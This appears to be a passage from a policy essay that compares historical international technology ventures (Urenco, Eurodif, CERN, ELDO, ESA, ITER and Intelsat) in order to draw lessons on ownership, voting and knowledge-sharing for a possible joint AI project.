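How much Khan took is still not entirely clear. The Dutch government's public report of 1980 could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately passed on secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that officials had concluded in 1979 that he had obtained parts of the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge, and that the public version left this out. The government did not release the full report until 2005. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that he won on appeal because of procedural mistakes.

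The rules should have stopped Khan, because all three governments had to approve access for anyone from a fourth country. But nobody told the Joint Committee about him, and a security officer had to retire over it. Nonproarchive's summary is inconsistent about whether Khan had clearance for secret papers. Clearance alone was a poor test anyway, because vetting was not designed to judge whether someone might help another country build a bomb.

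FDO was also slow to act on warnings. Frits Veerman, a photographer there, telephoned its parent company anonymously in 1975 about a foreign colleague. In September 1976 he told FDO's management of specific suspicions about Khan, who had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings. An officer of the Dutch security service was present. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman the following year, citing a lack of work. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority has since found it plausible that his reports were connected with his dismissal.

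The British and German authorities apparently did not learn of the leak for years, and in December 1979 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked in the Commons why it had taken "four long years" (Hansard (1979)). Another MP replied that Khan had never worked for Urenco and that the Dutch were to blame. This is true but not very reassuring, because a partner's subcontractor had access to the shared secrets.

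The reforms were modest. The energy secretary, David Howell, had reported in October that the Joint Committee considered the existing rules adequate in principle. The committee agreed to monitor more closely whether the countries followed them, to receive regular reports from the three security authorities, and to have experts study detailed improvements (Hansard (1979)). Stricter monitoring was a reasonable response to a failure to follow rules, but it came almost four years after Khan had left.

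National projects leak too, as Klaus Fuchs had shown, and a purely Dutch programme might also have employed Khan. But it would not have had German centrifuge documents for him to translate, so the merger increased how much one careless employer could lose.

### Using the machine without learning how to build it

The Joint Committee decides separately on exports of information and of equipment, so it can allow a centrifuge to go abroad while the drawings stay in Europe. Under this "black box" arrangement, the supplier makes the machines and keeps the design knowledge, while the plant's operators connect the gas and electricity and monitor the results. They don't need to open the sealed casing, and if a machine fails, they can isolate it and keep the plant running.

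The United States accepted an arrangement of this kind in the Treaty of Washington, which it signed with the three governments in 1992, and Urenco later built a plant at Eunice, New Mexico. The arrangement does allow some classified information about the plant into the United States. Urenco says this was one purpose of the treaty, presumably because American regulators had to know enough to license the plant. The treaty also extended the Almelo conditions to the United States.

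The United States seems to have gained little military capability from hosting Urenco's site. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) reports that the United States has no plant able to make highly enriched uranium and has hired another company, BWXT, to build a pilot plant for military needs. Still, the United States could seize the site and have its engineers take the machines apart. The arrangement works partly because the host is an ally and wants the supplier's continued help.

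France received similar terms in the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff. Its state-owned nuclear company, now Orano, bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the Urenco subsidiary that develops and makes the centrifuges. Orano uses these centrifuges in its own plant.

Britain has more freedom than the United States to use Urenco's centrifuges for military purposes. In June 2026 it formally asked Urenco to help it make fuel for military reactors again. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which the Almelo treaty forbids the joint enterprises to make for nuclear weapons. The treaty does not mention submarine fuel, and its ban on using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial use. Britain could therefore build a separate military plant, and the Joint Committee has no explicit power to refuse it the centrifuges.

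The partners could still try to block the supply through their votes in ETC. But the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved this right when Urenco began and that the company had to cooperate. The Panel is unsure whether anyone documented the reservation at the time, though the treaty's wording allows for it. An AI treaty that restricted only the joint body's military work would leave a similar gap, and the leading state would be best placed to use it.

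### Eurodif and Iran's ten per cent

In 1973 France organised a rival consortium, Eurodif, in which only France had the enrichment technology. The other partners helped pay for a single plant in France and bought its output. Iran joined through a French-Iranian company, Sofidif. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10%. The shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the plant, and Iran could expect a tenth of the enriched uranium.

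After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government abandoned its nuclear programme and cancelled the purchases, which led to a long dispute over the loan. In 1991, as the two sides were about to settle, Iran surprised the French by asking for uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest, and kept its shares, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that Eurodif never delivered any fuel to it. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 settlement Iran had neither access to the technology nor a right to take enriched uranium. By 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividends because of UN sanctions.

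Iran cites this as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must enrich its own uranium. The complaint is only partly fair, since Iran cancelled first. But when Iran changed its mind, its shares gave it no way to enforce the new decision. Arms Control Today also argues that Eurodif had a weakness even for partners on good terms with France, who could hardly judge whether the plant's investments were wise without technical information.

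Eurodif worked as a barrier to proliferation, because Iran learned nothing about enrichment from it. Iran got centrifuges elsewhere. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel reports that black marketeers sold Iran a Pakistani centrifuge that partly resembled the Dutch 4M.

### Ownership, use and knowledge in AI

| | Ownership | Use | Knowledge | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's founders | A third for each country | Can order enrichment and finance extra capacity | Shared designs | Partners with the weights and the training methods |
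| United States at Eunice | No stake in Urenco | A working plant on its soil | Limited information, without the know-how to build the machines | A host whose data centre runs locked weights |
| Iran in Eurodif | 10%, indirectly | A claim on a tenth of the output, later lost | None | A shareholder that uses the model through the developer's interface |

Governments could write the same divisions into an AI treaty, but the divisions would be harder to maintain, because a thief who took model weights would need only chips to use them. Khan's knowledge saved Pakistan time, but Pakistan still had to build an industry, and other governments had a chance to notice its orders abroad, which included 6,200 steel tubes. A host that opened a centrifuge would also have to learn how to manufacture thousands more, whereas it could use extracted model weights at once. A black box for AI would therefore depend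 on chips that can run a model without letting the host read its weights.

Customers can also learn more from using an AI model than from using enriched uranium. A power station can run on enriched uranium for decades without its owner learning anything about centrifuges, but a customer can collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them. Even a leaked copy of the weights, however, would not give its holder the means to train the next model, so some of the separation between using the technology and knowing how to make it would remain.

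A partner with only access to the model would be in a weaker position than Eurodif's customers. A country can stockpile enough reactor fuel to run its power stations for years after a supplier cuts it off, but it can't stockpile a model's answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. The partner could reasonably demand that a reserve copy of the weights be kept in a third country and released if the leading state closed the interface. The leading state would then have to secure another building and another set of subcontractors.

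## CERN, ELDO, ESA and ITER: joint laboratories and divided work

Governments that want to build something expensive together can pay one organisation to do the work, or each can build a part of it at home. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, works in the first way. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) worked in the second, giving each stage of a rocket to a different country, and it never put a satellite into orbit. People who propose a joint AI laboratory often compare it to CERN, which was a new laboratory. ELDO is the closer parallel to converting a national project, because its rocket began as a British missile.

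### One laboratory and equal votes

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Members can still withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

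Each member country has one vote on CERN's Council, and a simple majority decides ordinary questions. The budget needs two thirds of the members voting. Appointing a Director-General or starting a large new programme needs two thirds of all members, and admitting a new country needs a unanimous vote. Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years, so a rich country pays far more than a poor one for the same vote. If all twelve founding members voted on a budget, the eight smallest contributors could pass it against the four largest.

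The Director-General runs the laboratory, and neither he nor the staff may take instructions from any government. A country that joins late must pay extra towards equipment the others have already bought, which discourages governments from waiting to see whether the project works.

These rules made CERN quite independent, and some governments came to regret it. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) describes how the British Foreign Office, alarmed by CERN's rising budgets in the early 1960s, proposed that governments bypass their own Council delegates and agree on a spending ceiling. CERN's management and an inner group of civil servants and senior scientists on the Council defeated the proposal. When many of the same governments set up the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), they gave it a similar Council but capped its spending for eight years at about $306 million.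 Finance ministries would probably demand a cap on an AI laboratory's spending too, and a cap fixed for eight years could easily leave the laboratory without enough compute to stay at the frontier.

### Britain's cancelled missile

Britain began developing the Blue Streak missile in the mid-1950s to carry its own nuclear weapons. The missile used liquid fuel and could not be moved, so in a crisis Britain would have had to fire it first or risk losing it. *The Launch of ELDO* (Krige, 1993) reports that the government had spent about £60 million by early 1960 and expected the total to reach at least £500 million. The government cancelled the missile that April and decided to buy an American one.

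Ministers then looked to reuse the rocket as a satellite launcher, which would reduce Britain's dependence on American rockets and spare the government some embarrassment over the wasted money. Prime Minister Macmillan also hoped that a joint project would help Britain join the European Economic Community. His chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, objected that liquid-fuelled rockets were obsolete. Britain told potential partners that finishing a launcher would cost about £50 million, a figure Krige calls "hopelessly unrealistic". Officials had just estimated that finishing the missile would cost roughly five times as much.

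The French wanted to build the second stage themselves. For a time they also demanded information on guidance and on the re-entry head, which protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. This information would have helped them build nuclear missiles. Some of Blue Streak's technology was American, and Britain had promised Washington that it would remove the military features and protect American secrets. France dropped the demand in January 1961, when President de Gaulle met Macmillan just before a conference on the project.

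Military capabilities would be harder to remove from an AI model than from a rocket. Engineers can leave off a rocket's re-entry head, but a model's hacking skills are stored in the same weights as its ordinary programming skills. Partners who received the weights for civilian use would probably get much of the military value as well.

Under the final ELDO agreement, Britain supplied Blue Streak as the first stage, France built the second and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands provided ground equipment, and Australia contributed its launch site at Woomera instead of money. Britain paid 38.79% of the budget, France 23.93% and Germany 18.92%. The large countries insisted that each annual budget be approved by two thirds of the members and by countries paying 85% of the money. Any one of the three largest contributors could therefore block a budget,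 but Belgium and the Netherlands, which paid less than 3% each, could not block one even together.

Britain shared Blue Streak because it no longer wanted the missile and hoped to join the European Economic Community. These motives were a weak basis for a project that would last a decade. De Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry in January 1963, a year before ELDO formally came into being, and so removed the main reason for ELDO's largest contributor to take part. The Labour government that took office in 1964 saw no commercial case for the launcher and preferred to use American ones.

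### Eleven launches and no satellite

ELDO named its rocket Europa. The first flight, on 5 June 1964, tested Blue Streak alone, and all three stages first flew together in November 1968, according to ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014). The eleventh and last flight, from French Guiana on 5 November 1971, ended in an explosion after about two and a half minutes. Deutsches Museum's *Europa rocket* calls none of the launches satisfactory. That judgment is harsh on some early first-stage tests, but no Europa ever delivered a satellite to orbit. ELDO's budget grew to almost four times the original estimate.

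Each government managed its own stage of the rocket and gave the contracts to its own firms, so ELDO's headquarters had little control over the design or spending. For the 1971 launch, the stages travelled to French Guiana separately, each with a national team that had written its own computer programs to monitor its stage.

Badenoch explains in *Europe goes up with a bang* that the inquiry into the explosion blamed the way the parts fitted together, not the individual parts. The British company Marconi had supplied guidance and control units without further information. The German engineers who mounted the units in the third stage did not know how they worked and took no responsibility for them.

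Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who helped found CERN, had warned in December 1961 about "the difficulty of matching three stages and the satellite" when four countries were making them. Krige later argued that the experts had disagreed with one another too, though he had once leaned towards the view that politicians simply ignored them. He also points out that the explosions were only part of why ELDO closed. France had decided to lead a new launcher, the United States had cancelled a space vehicle that ELDO was going to help build, and Britain wanted a single European space agency.

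Better management might have got Europa into orbit, but it would not have made the rocket competitive with American ones. Dividing the work still did a lot of damage, but governments had a political reason for it. They paid for the rocket partly so that their own engineers could learn to build a stage, and an ELDO with one contractor might have had fewer members to pay for it.

### Geographic return and optional programmes

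The European Space Agency (ESA), founded under a 1975 convention, merged ELDO with ESRO. Like ELDO's rocket, ESA's first launcher, Ariane, used parts from several countries, but France paid most of the cost and managed the whole project. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979 (ESA, 2013) and became a success. This suggests that the multinational parts were less of a problem for ELDO than the lack of anyone with authority over all of them.

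Having a lead country did not permanently solve the problem of divided responsibility. European Sources Online's *‘The Europa syndrome’* describes the loss of an Ariane 5 in December 2002 after its engine nozzle failed. A Swedish firm had built the nozzle for a German firm, which worked for a French contractor, which took orders from the launch company. Two space agencies and an industrial architect set the specifications. Investigators named these layers of delegated responsibility as the root cause.

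ESA also inherited ESRO's rule of geographic return, then known as "just return". A country that paid a certain share of the budget was supposed to receive about the same share, by value, of the technically interesting contracts. ESRO tracked this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = share of contracts ÷ share of contributions

Italy's return coefficient, its share of ESRO's contracts divided by its share of the budget, was roughly 0.75 in the mid-1960s. France's was about 2, while Spain's and Denmark's were between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. To distribute contracts more evenly, ESRO encouraged firms from different countries to bid together, and when bids were roughly equal it chose the one that spread the work best.

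Geographic return makes it easier for a parliament to approve funding, but it means choosing some suppliers by nationality. This would be awkward in AI because few countries have firms that can train a frontier model or make the leading chips. Most members would have to take their return in other forms, such as data-centre construction or cheap compute, and would learn less.

Italy's low coefficient also led it to refuse, in 1968, to pay for two satellites that were over budget and gave its firms hardly any work. This set a precedent for optional programmes. At the end of 1970 France threatened to leave unless every member accepted the need for a European launcher, and the Dutch answered that "unanimity cannot be commanded and participation cannot be compulsory". The governments adopted optional programmes in two package deals in 1971 and 1973. A member pays only for the ones it joins, and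 the country that most wants an expensive one pays most of the cost and manages it.

Only ESA's science programme was mandatory, because governments feared that too few members would otherwise pay for it. An AI organisation could likewise require all members to contribute to safety research and let each choose whether to join a training run. Ho and colleagues note that AI safety is a public good and may lack funding by default, since everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

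### ITER's parts in kind

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Europe, as host, pays almost half of the construction cost, and the other six split the rest equally. Members contribute mostly in kind, each ordering certain components from its own industry and shipping them to France. The money for these components is therefore spent at home, and firms in several countries learn to make fusion equipment.

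ITER drew up one schedule in 2016 and proposed a slower one in 2024. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the two:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, research with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year slip in the first row is less serious than it looks, because the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value. The other two rows are a fairer comparison and show delays of three and four years since 2016.

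Nobody can give a reliable total cost for ITER, which explains that most members do not have to publish what their components cost them. ITER put the extra cost of the 2024 plan to its central organisation at €5 billion, a figure then still under review. More is known about the European Union's spending. Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* reports that the EU's estimate for its share of construction had reached €12 billion in 2008 prices, compared with the €6.6 billion that governments approved in 2010. In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. The 2010 and 2025 figures may not cover the same things or use the same prices, so they don't show how much the cost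 has risen.

ITER is weaker evidence against divided work than ELDO is. The official explanation for the delays lists the pandemic, overoptimistic planning, quality problems and the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before. The machine is nearly ten times larger than any existing one of its type, and a single country might have struggled to build it too. Sharing out the components probably made the quality problems harder to catch and fix, but it is unclear by how much. The project has also done better since it reorganised. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that by July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor chamber, the latest almost six months ahead of the new schedule.

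Supplying parts in kind also ties the members together. Russia has kept its role in ITER despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) notes. Members have a reason not to expel a country that makes components they would otherwise have to learn to make themselves. In an AI project, supplying something hard to replace could similarly reassure a partner that the leading state might want to push out.

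### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase covers at least three kinds of institution. An open research laboratory would give scientists from many countries large shared computers and publish what they produce. A safety-only laboratory would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, and leave building frontier models to others. A consolidated frontier developer would pool the resources of countries and companies to build the most capable AI.

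In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project, a laboratory modelled on CERN and ITER that would work only on safety. It would bring together leading researchers and give them compute, engineers and, through agreements with developers, access to advanced models. Access is the weak point, because researchers who can examine a model closely may be able to copy it, and companies have good commercial reasons to refuse. However, some safety work can be done through an ordinary interface, and research on a model's inner workings needs the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the risky systems, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting them hold posts in both places.

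The same paper's Frontier AI Collaborative would develop frontier AI or buy access to it, and distribute it to countries that could not afford their own. It comes closer to a joint developer, but its precedents are not laboratories. They include Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, the IAEA's fuel reserve, and the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Because the same AI model can have civilian and military uses, Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative may need to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

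Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who helped write the 2023 paper and later left OpenAI, has since used the CERN label for a consolidated developer. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written around the end of 2024, proposes a civilian project that would gradually become the world's leading AI developer. It would take four overlapping steps:

1. Companies and governments design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
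2. They work together on safety research and agree on a plan for making AI much more capable.
3. They pool compute, staff and methods, and take AI well beyond human level.
4. They distribute the benefits, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the models.

Security comes first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the partners pooled. Brundage would have the United States lead from the start, with close allies and the countries that matter most for chip-making joining early. He thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long. Participants would commit in small matching steps. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second would do the same, and the first would then go up to 3%. This seems workable among large American companies, but few foreign governments have enough compute to match them.

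Brundage says he has not settled how members would vote under his plan, and he worries that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow down the joint project. He suggests having randomly chosen people make some decisions. He is also unsure about military work, and considers letting the project develop defensive systems.

As a security measure, he suggests dividing knowledge of the training methods among teams so that no single leaker or defector could take everything, though he admits that this might make the project hard for outsiders to trust. It could also make the project hard to run. ELDO had this problem when the German engineers had to install Marconi's units, which nobody had explained to them.

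| Version | What it keeps from CERN | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Open research laboratory | Shared equipment, published results, civilian work | The results may have commercial and military value |
| AI Safety Project | Pooled equipment and researchers, published safety findings | Companies supply the models, and governments need not run it |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Pooled money for something most members could not afford alone | It may buy from companies, and it restricts access to the weights |
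| Brundage's project | Joint civilian development, with many countries having a say | The weights stay secret, some methods may too, and military work is an open question |

Other plans for joint laboratories range from the European Future AI Initiative, which would proceed without the leading state, to MAGIC, a single global laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI.

### The objection to CERN as a model

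Critics of comparing AI to CERN say that CERN could be open because nobody could make much money or win a war with its results. If so, its success is weak evidence about a technology that offers both profit and military advantage. European space research provides a rough test, because the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) copied CERN's structure in a field where governments saw commercial and military uses.

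The result mostly supports the critics, because governments with a similar institution behaved quite differently when they had more at stake. In particle physics, as Krige and Russo explain, governments were willing to put the European programme ahead of their national ones. In space, the larger countries insisted on keeping national programmes alongside the joint one and repeatedly questioned whether they needed the joint one. They also turned ESRO into a tool of industrial policy and argued over contracts. The comparison is imperfect because the cap on ESRO's budget came from Britain's experience with CERN and had little to do with the value of space technology.

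CERN is also a poor precedent for a state that leads in AI. Its founders did not have to hand over a programme that gave one of them a military advantage, so they gave up little by accepting equal votes. The United States would give up a great deal if it let a majority of small countries make decisions about its most capable AI.

The objection applies less to CERN's internal rules. An AI laboratory that keeps its model weights secret could still have staff who take no orders from governments, contributions based on national income, and an entry fee for countries that join later. Urenco has lasted for half a century without publishing its centrifuge designs, so joint projects can survive without openness. But they need stricter controls on access to information, which CERN never had to develop.

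A laboratory devoted only to safety research would best fit the name "CERN for AI". Much of its work would be worth publishing, even to rivals, because a country is safer if its competitors' AI is reliable too. But the laboratory would depend on companies for access to their models, whereas CERN's physicists have always had their own machines.

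## Intelsat: an American satellite lead turned into a shared system

Communications satellites relay telephone calls, television and data between distant ground stations. In the early 1960s only the United States had launched any. In 1964 it put its planned worldwide system under Intelsat, an organisation it owned jointly with other countries. Unlike CERN's founders, who had pooled research of little commercial or military value, the United States was sharing a technology that it dominated and expected to be lucrative.

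Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives the main dates. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite communications system in May 1961. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set it up with other countries, and the first governments signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Definitive agreements replaced the interim ones in February 1973, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

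### Why Washington shared

The Soviet Union followed Sputnik by putting the first man in space on 12 April 1961. Two days later, Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in a speech to Congress in May. Cochetti (2024) points out that Kennedy justified the effort in that speech by citing its impact on "the minds of men everywhere". In his June *Letter to the Vice President on the Need for Developing Operational Communications Satellites* (1961), Kennedy asked for a system that gave particular attention to newly developing nations.

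Communications satellites suited this purpose because the United States led in them while trailing in the rest of the space race. William Carter, who handled the subject at the State Department, said in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985) that rivalry with the Soviet Union explained the urgency. A system open to the world would earn the United States more credit than one it ran alone.

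The government also wanted to prevent a private monopoly. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite network. Its satellites would fly at medium altitude and move across the sky, so each ground station would need at least two tracking antennas, one to follow the satellite in use and one to pick up the next. Carter, who had worked on foreign aid, concluded that developing countries had too little telephone traffic to pay for such stations.

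A geostationary satellite orbits in step with the Earth's rotation, so it stays above one spot and works with simpler ground stations. AT&T objected to the delay. A signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel about 36,000 km up and the same distance down, so a caller waits about half a second for a reply. Carter suspected that European telephone authorities preferred AT&T's design partly because it would keep calls to and from poorer countries running through London and Paris. Recalling this more than twenty years later, he admitted that he might be flattering himself about how early he had seen the importance of the choice. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites, which Forethought takes as evidence that a joint project can steer a technology in a better direction. Forethought also accepts that AT&T could probably have started an international service sooner, though not a global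 one.

The United States could have launched satellites without other countries' permission, but it needed their cooperation to run the service. A call needs a ground station at each end, so other countries had to build stations or let Americans build them. The satellites also needed radio frequencies, which governments allocated through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where each country has one vote. After the ITU assigned the frequencies in 1963, Kennedy repeated, in a statement published by the American Presidency Project, that every country could take part in the system's "ownership, management, and use".

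Officials had spent most of their effort on the American side, and Carter recalled that for the international side "there really was no plan at all". The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected legislation to take longer, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. Congress compromised on COMSAT, a private company with some public control. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

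### A small negotiation outside the United Nations

Some State Department officials wanted a body like the UN, with one vote for each country. Carter and his colleagues thought it would become a debating society and take years to agree on anything. Washington also feared that the Soviet Union would stall talks at the UN. It wanted weighted voting as well, which developing countries would probably have opposed.

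COMSAT preferred separate deals with each country, which was how telephone companies usually arranged their cables. The Europeans refused because they expected the Americans to get the better of them one at a time. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, written in March 1964, describes the Europeans' irritation with COMSAT's insistence on bilateral talks, and a European letter from that month described them as "determined to negotiate in common". The United States accepted a European bloc but insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Negotiating with the bloc was probably faster than holding twenty separate negotiations.

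American officials approached the Soviet Union several times in 1963 without success. When the two sides met in June 1964, the Soviet delegates said their country did not yet have a communications satellite, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Americans left the agreement open to any member of the ITU, including the Soviet Union, but would not wait for the Soviets to join. A Soviet-led system, Intersputnik, followed in 1971 and stayed small.

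The talks also went quickly because the governments put off the hardest questions. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting in Rome that February, separated a simple interim arrangement from a later, definitive organisation. It noted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. The department expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the definitive organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. They did, and the parties signed in August, two years after Congress passed the Act.

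### Counting the votes

The interim agreements created a committee in which each member's votes equalled its share of the investment. The negotiators based the shares on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. They included domestic calls over more than 2,000 km, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. According to Slotten's *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (2015), Britain also favoured weighted voting and took the International Monetary Fund as its model.

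An annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original shares. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The last column below shows each original share multiplied by 0.83, which is what it would be if newcomers took all 17%.

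| Members | Votes in 1964 (%) | Votes after full dilution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1%, which must be a mistake, because full dilution would have reduced that share to 49.9%, less than a majority. Forethought also states that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. That fits the annex's figure of 61%, which full dilution would have reduced to 50.6%.

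The United States could pass ordinary decisions by itself, since they needed only a majority of the votes cast. It could not hold a meeting by itself, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 points. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's own vote. At the start this came to:

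61 + 12.5 = 73.5

The other members had 39 points, so they could pass nothing important without the United States. The United States could get 8.5 points from Canada, Australia and Japan, but it needed another four from Europe to pass an important decision. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply those four points alone, and Italy and Switzerland could supply them together. The Europeans had 30.5 points and could block a decision only if they stayed almost completely united. Britain, France and West Germany together could not block one, because the United States could still draw on the remaining allies' 18.4 points.

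If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra requirement for some matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The lower requirement applied to the choice of satellite for basic global coverage and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build the first system. Europe could therefore delay that system for two months but could not stop it if those three countries sided with the United States.

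Europe's position would weaken as countries joined, because the thresholds stayed at 12.5 and 8.5 while the founders' shares shrank. After full dilution, newcomers voting together could give the United States all the extra votes it needed without European support. Canada, Australia and Japan combined would no longer meet even the lower threshold. In practice the committee had to seek unanimity first and usually reached it, so the vote shares are mainly a guide to what each side could threaten.

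### What members received

Members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid. The first budget was $200 million, so the American share cost $122 million, the French share $12.2 million and the Vatican's $100,000. Each partner also paid its percentage of what COMSAT had already spent, with interest, and the committee took over COMSAT's existing contracts. This made the American project already under way, including the Early Bird satellite, joint property without restarting it. An AI agreement could use the same method to charge partners that join later for their share of the research and data centres the leading state had already paid for.

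Instead of investing directly, a government could name a public or private telecommunications body to sign a second agreement, which covered money and operations. COMSAT signed for the United States, a company for Japan and the Postmaster General for Britain. Members paid for the satellite capacity they used, and the charges included a return on capital for the investors. Countries that did not join could still lease channels.

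Members could own ground stations and bid for contracts. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, the committee tried to distribute the work in proportion to investment. This guaranteed members less than geographic return would have, because a country whose firms could not match the best bid was not entitled to any contracts. By the early 1970s the United States had supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but was receiving 92% of its spending.

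The agreement also limited access to the technology more than Forethought's phrase "free access to all inventions" suggests. Members could use inventions and technical data from new Intelsat contracts without royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the rule excluded everything about rockets. They could also nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs. Members could therefore learn about satellites, but they still depended on the United States to launch them.

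Washington used that dependence to protect Intelsat. A 1965 presidential directive restricted American help with foreign communications satellites that might compete with it. In 1968 France and West Germany asked the United States to launch Symphonie, their joint satellite. The Americans agreed only if it was experimental, and the Europeans took this as a refusal to launch a commercial one. This was one reason European governments decided to build their own launcher, Ariane.

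### From interim to definitive terms

The interim agreement required the committee to recommend definitive arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members were to aim for a new agreement by January 1970. That agreement had to protect existing investments, remain open to all ITU members and give every party some say in general policy.

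The agreement set no expiry date for the interim terms, which stayed in force until their replacement was ready. This protected the service from interruption but meant that delay favoured the United States. Negotiations began in February 1969 and stalled over competing proposals. Japan and Australia suggested a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and the delegates agreed the text in May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

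The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the definitive terms. They created three main bodies:

- an Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote;
- a Meeting of Signatories, where each telecommunications body had one vote;
- a Board of Governors of roughly 20 people, who ran the system and had votes weighted by use.

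The first two bodies needed a two-thirds majority on substantive matters. They gave small countries equal votes, but the Assembly mostly discussed policy and made recommendations. The Board still controlled the budget and approved contracts, so the founders had put equal voting where it would take the least power from the large users.

No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes. If the United States accounted for half of the system's use, the other governors would split the extra ten percentage points equally, getting about half a point each on a board of 20. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the weighted votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their weight.

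The second rule took away America's automatic veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but 17 of the 20 governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision. To pass one under the weighted rule, it needed the support of at least three other governors who together held another 26.7% of the votes.

COMSAT also lost its job as manager in stages. It kept a management contract for six years, until February 1979, while Intelsat appointed a secretary general and then a director general. This gave the new organisation time to hire staff who could supervise the technical work. A company running an AI project could hand over management in a similar way, though its partners would probably not want to wait six years before anyone besides its engineers understood the system.

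The United States could have refused these terms. The new agreement could take effect only if two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the investment shares, accepted it. The United States held more than a third of the shares, so nobody could replace the interim system without its consent. But it had promised to renegotiate, and it had already secured the early decisions it cared about most, including the type of satellite.

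### How the monopoly ended

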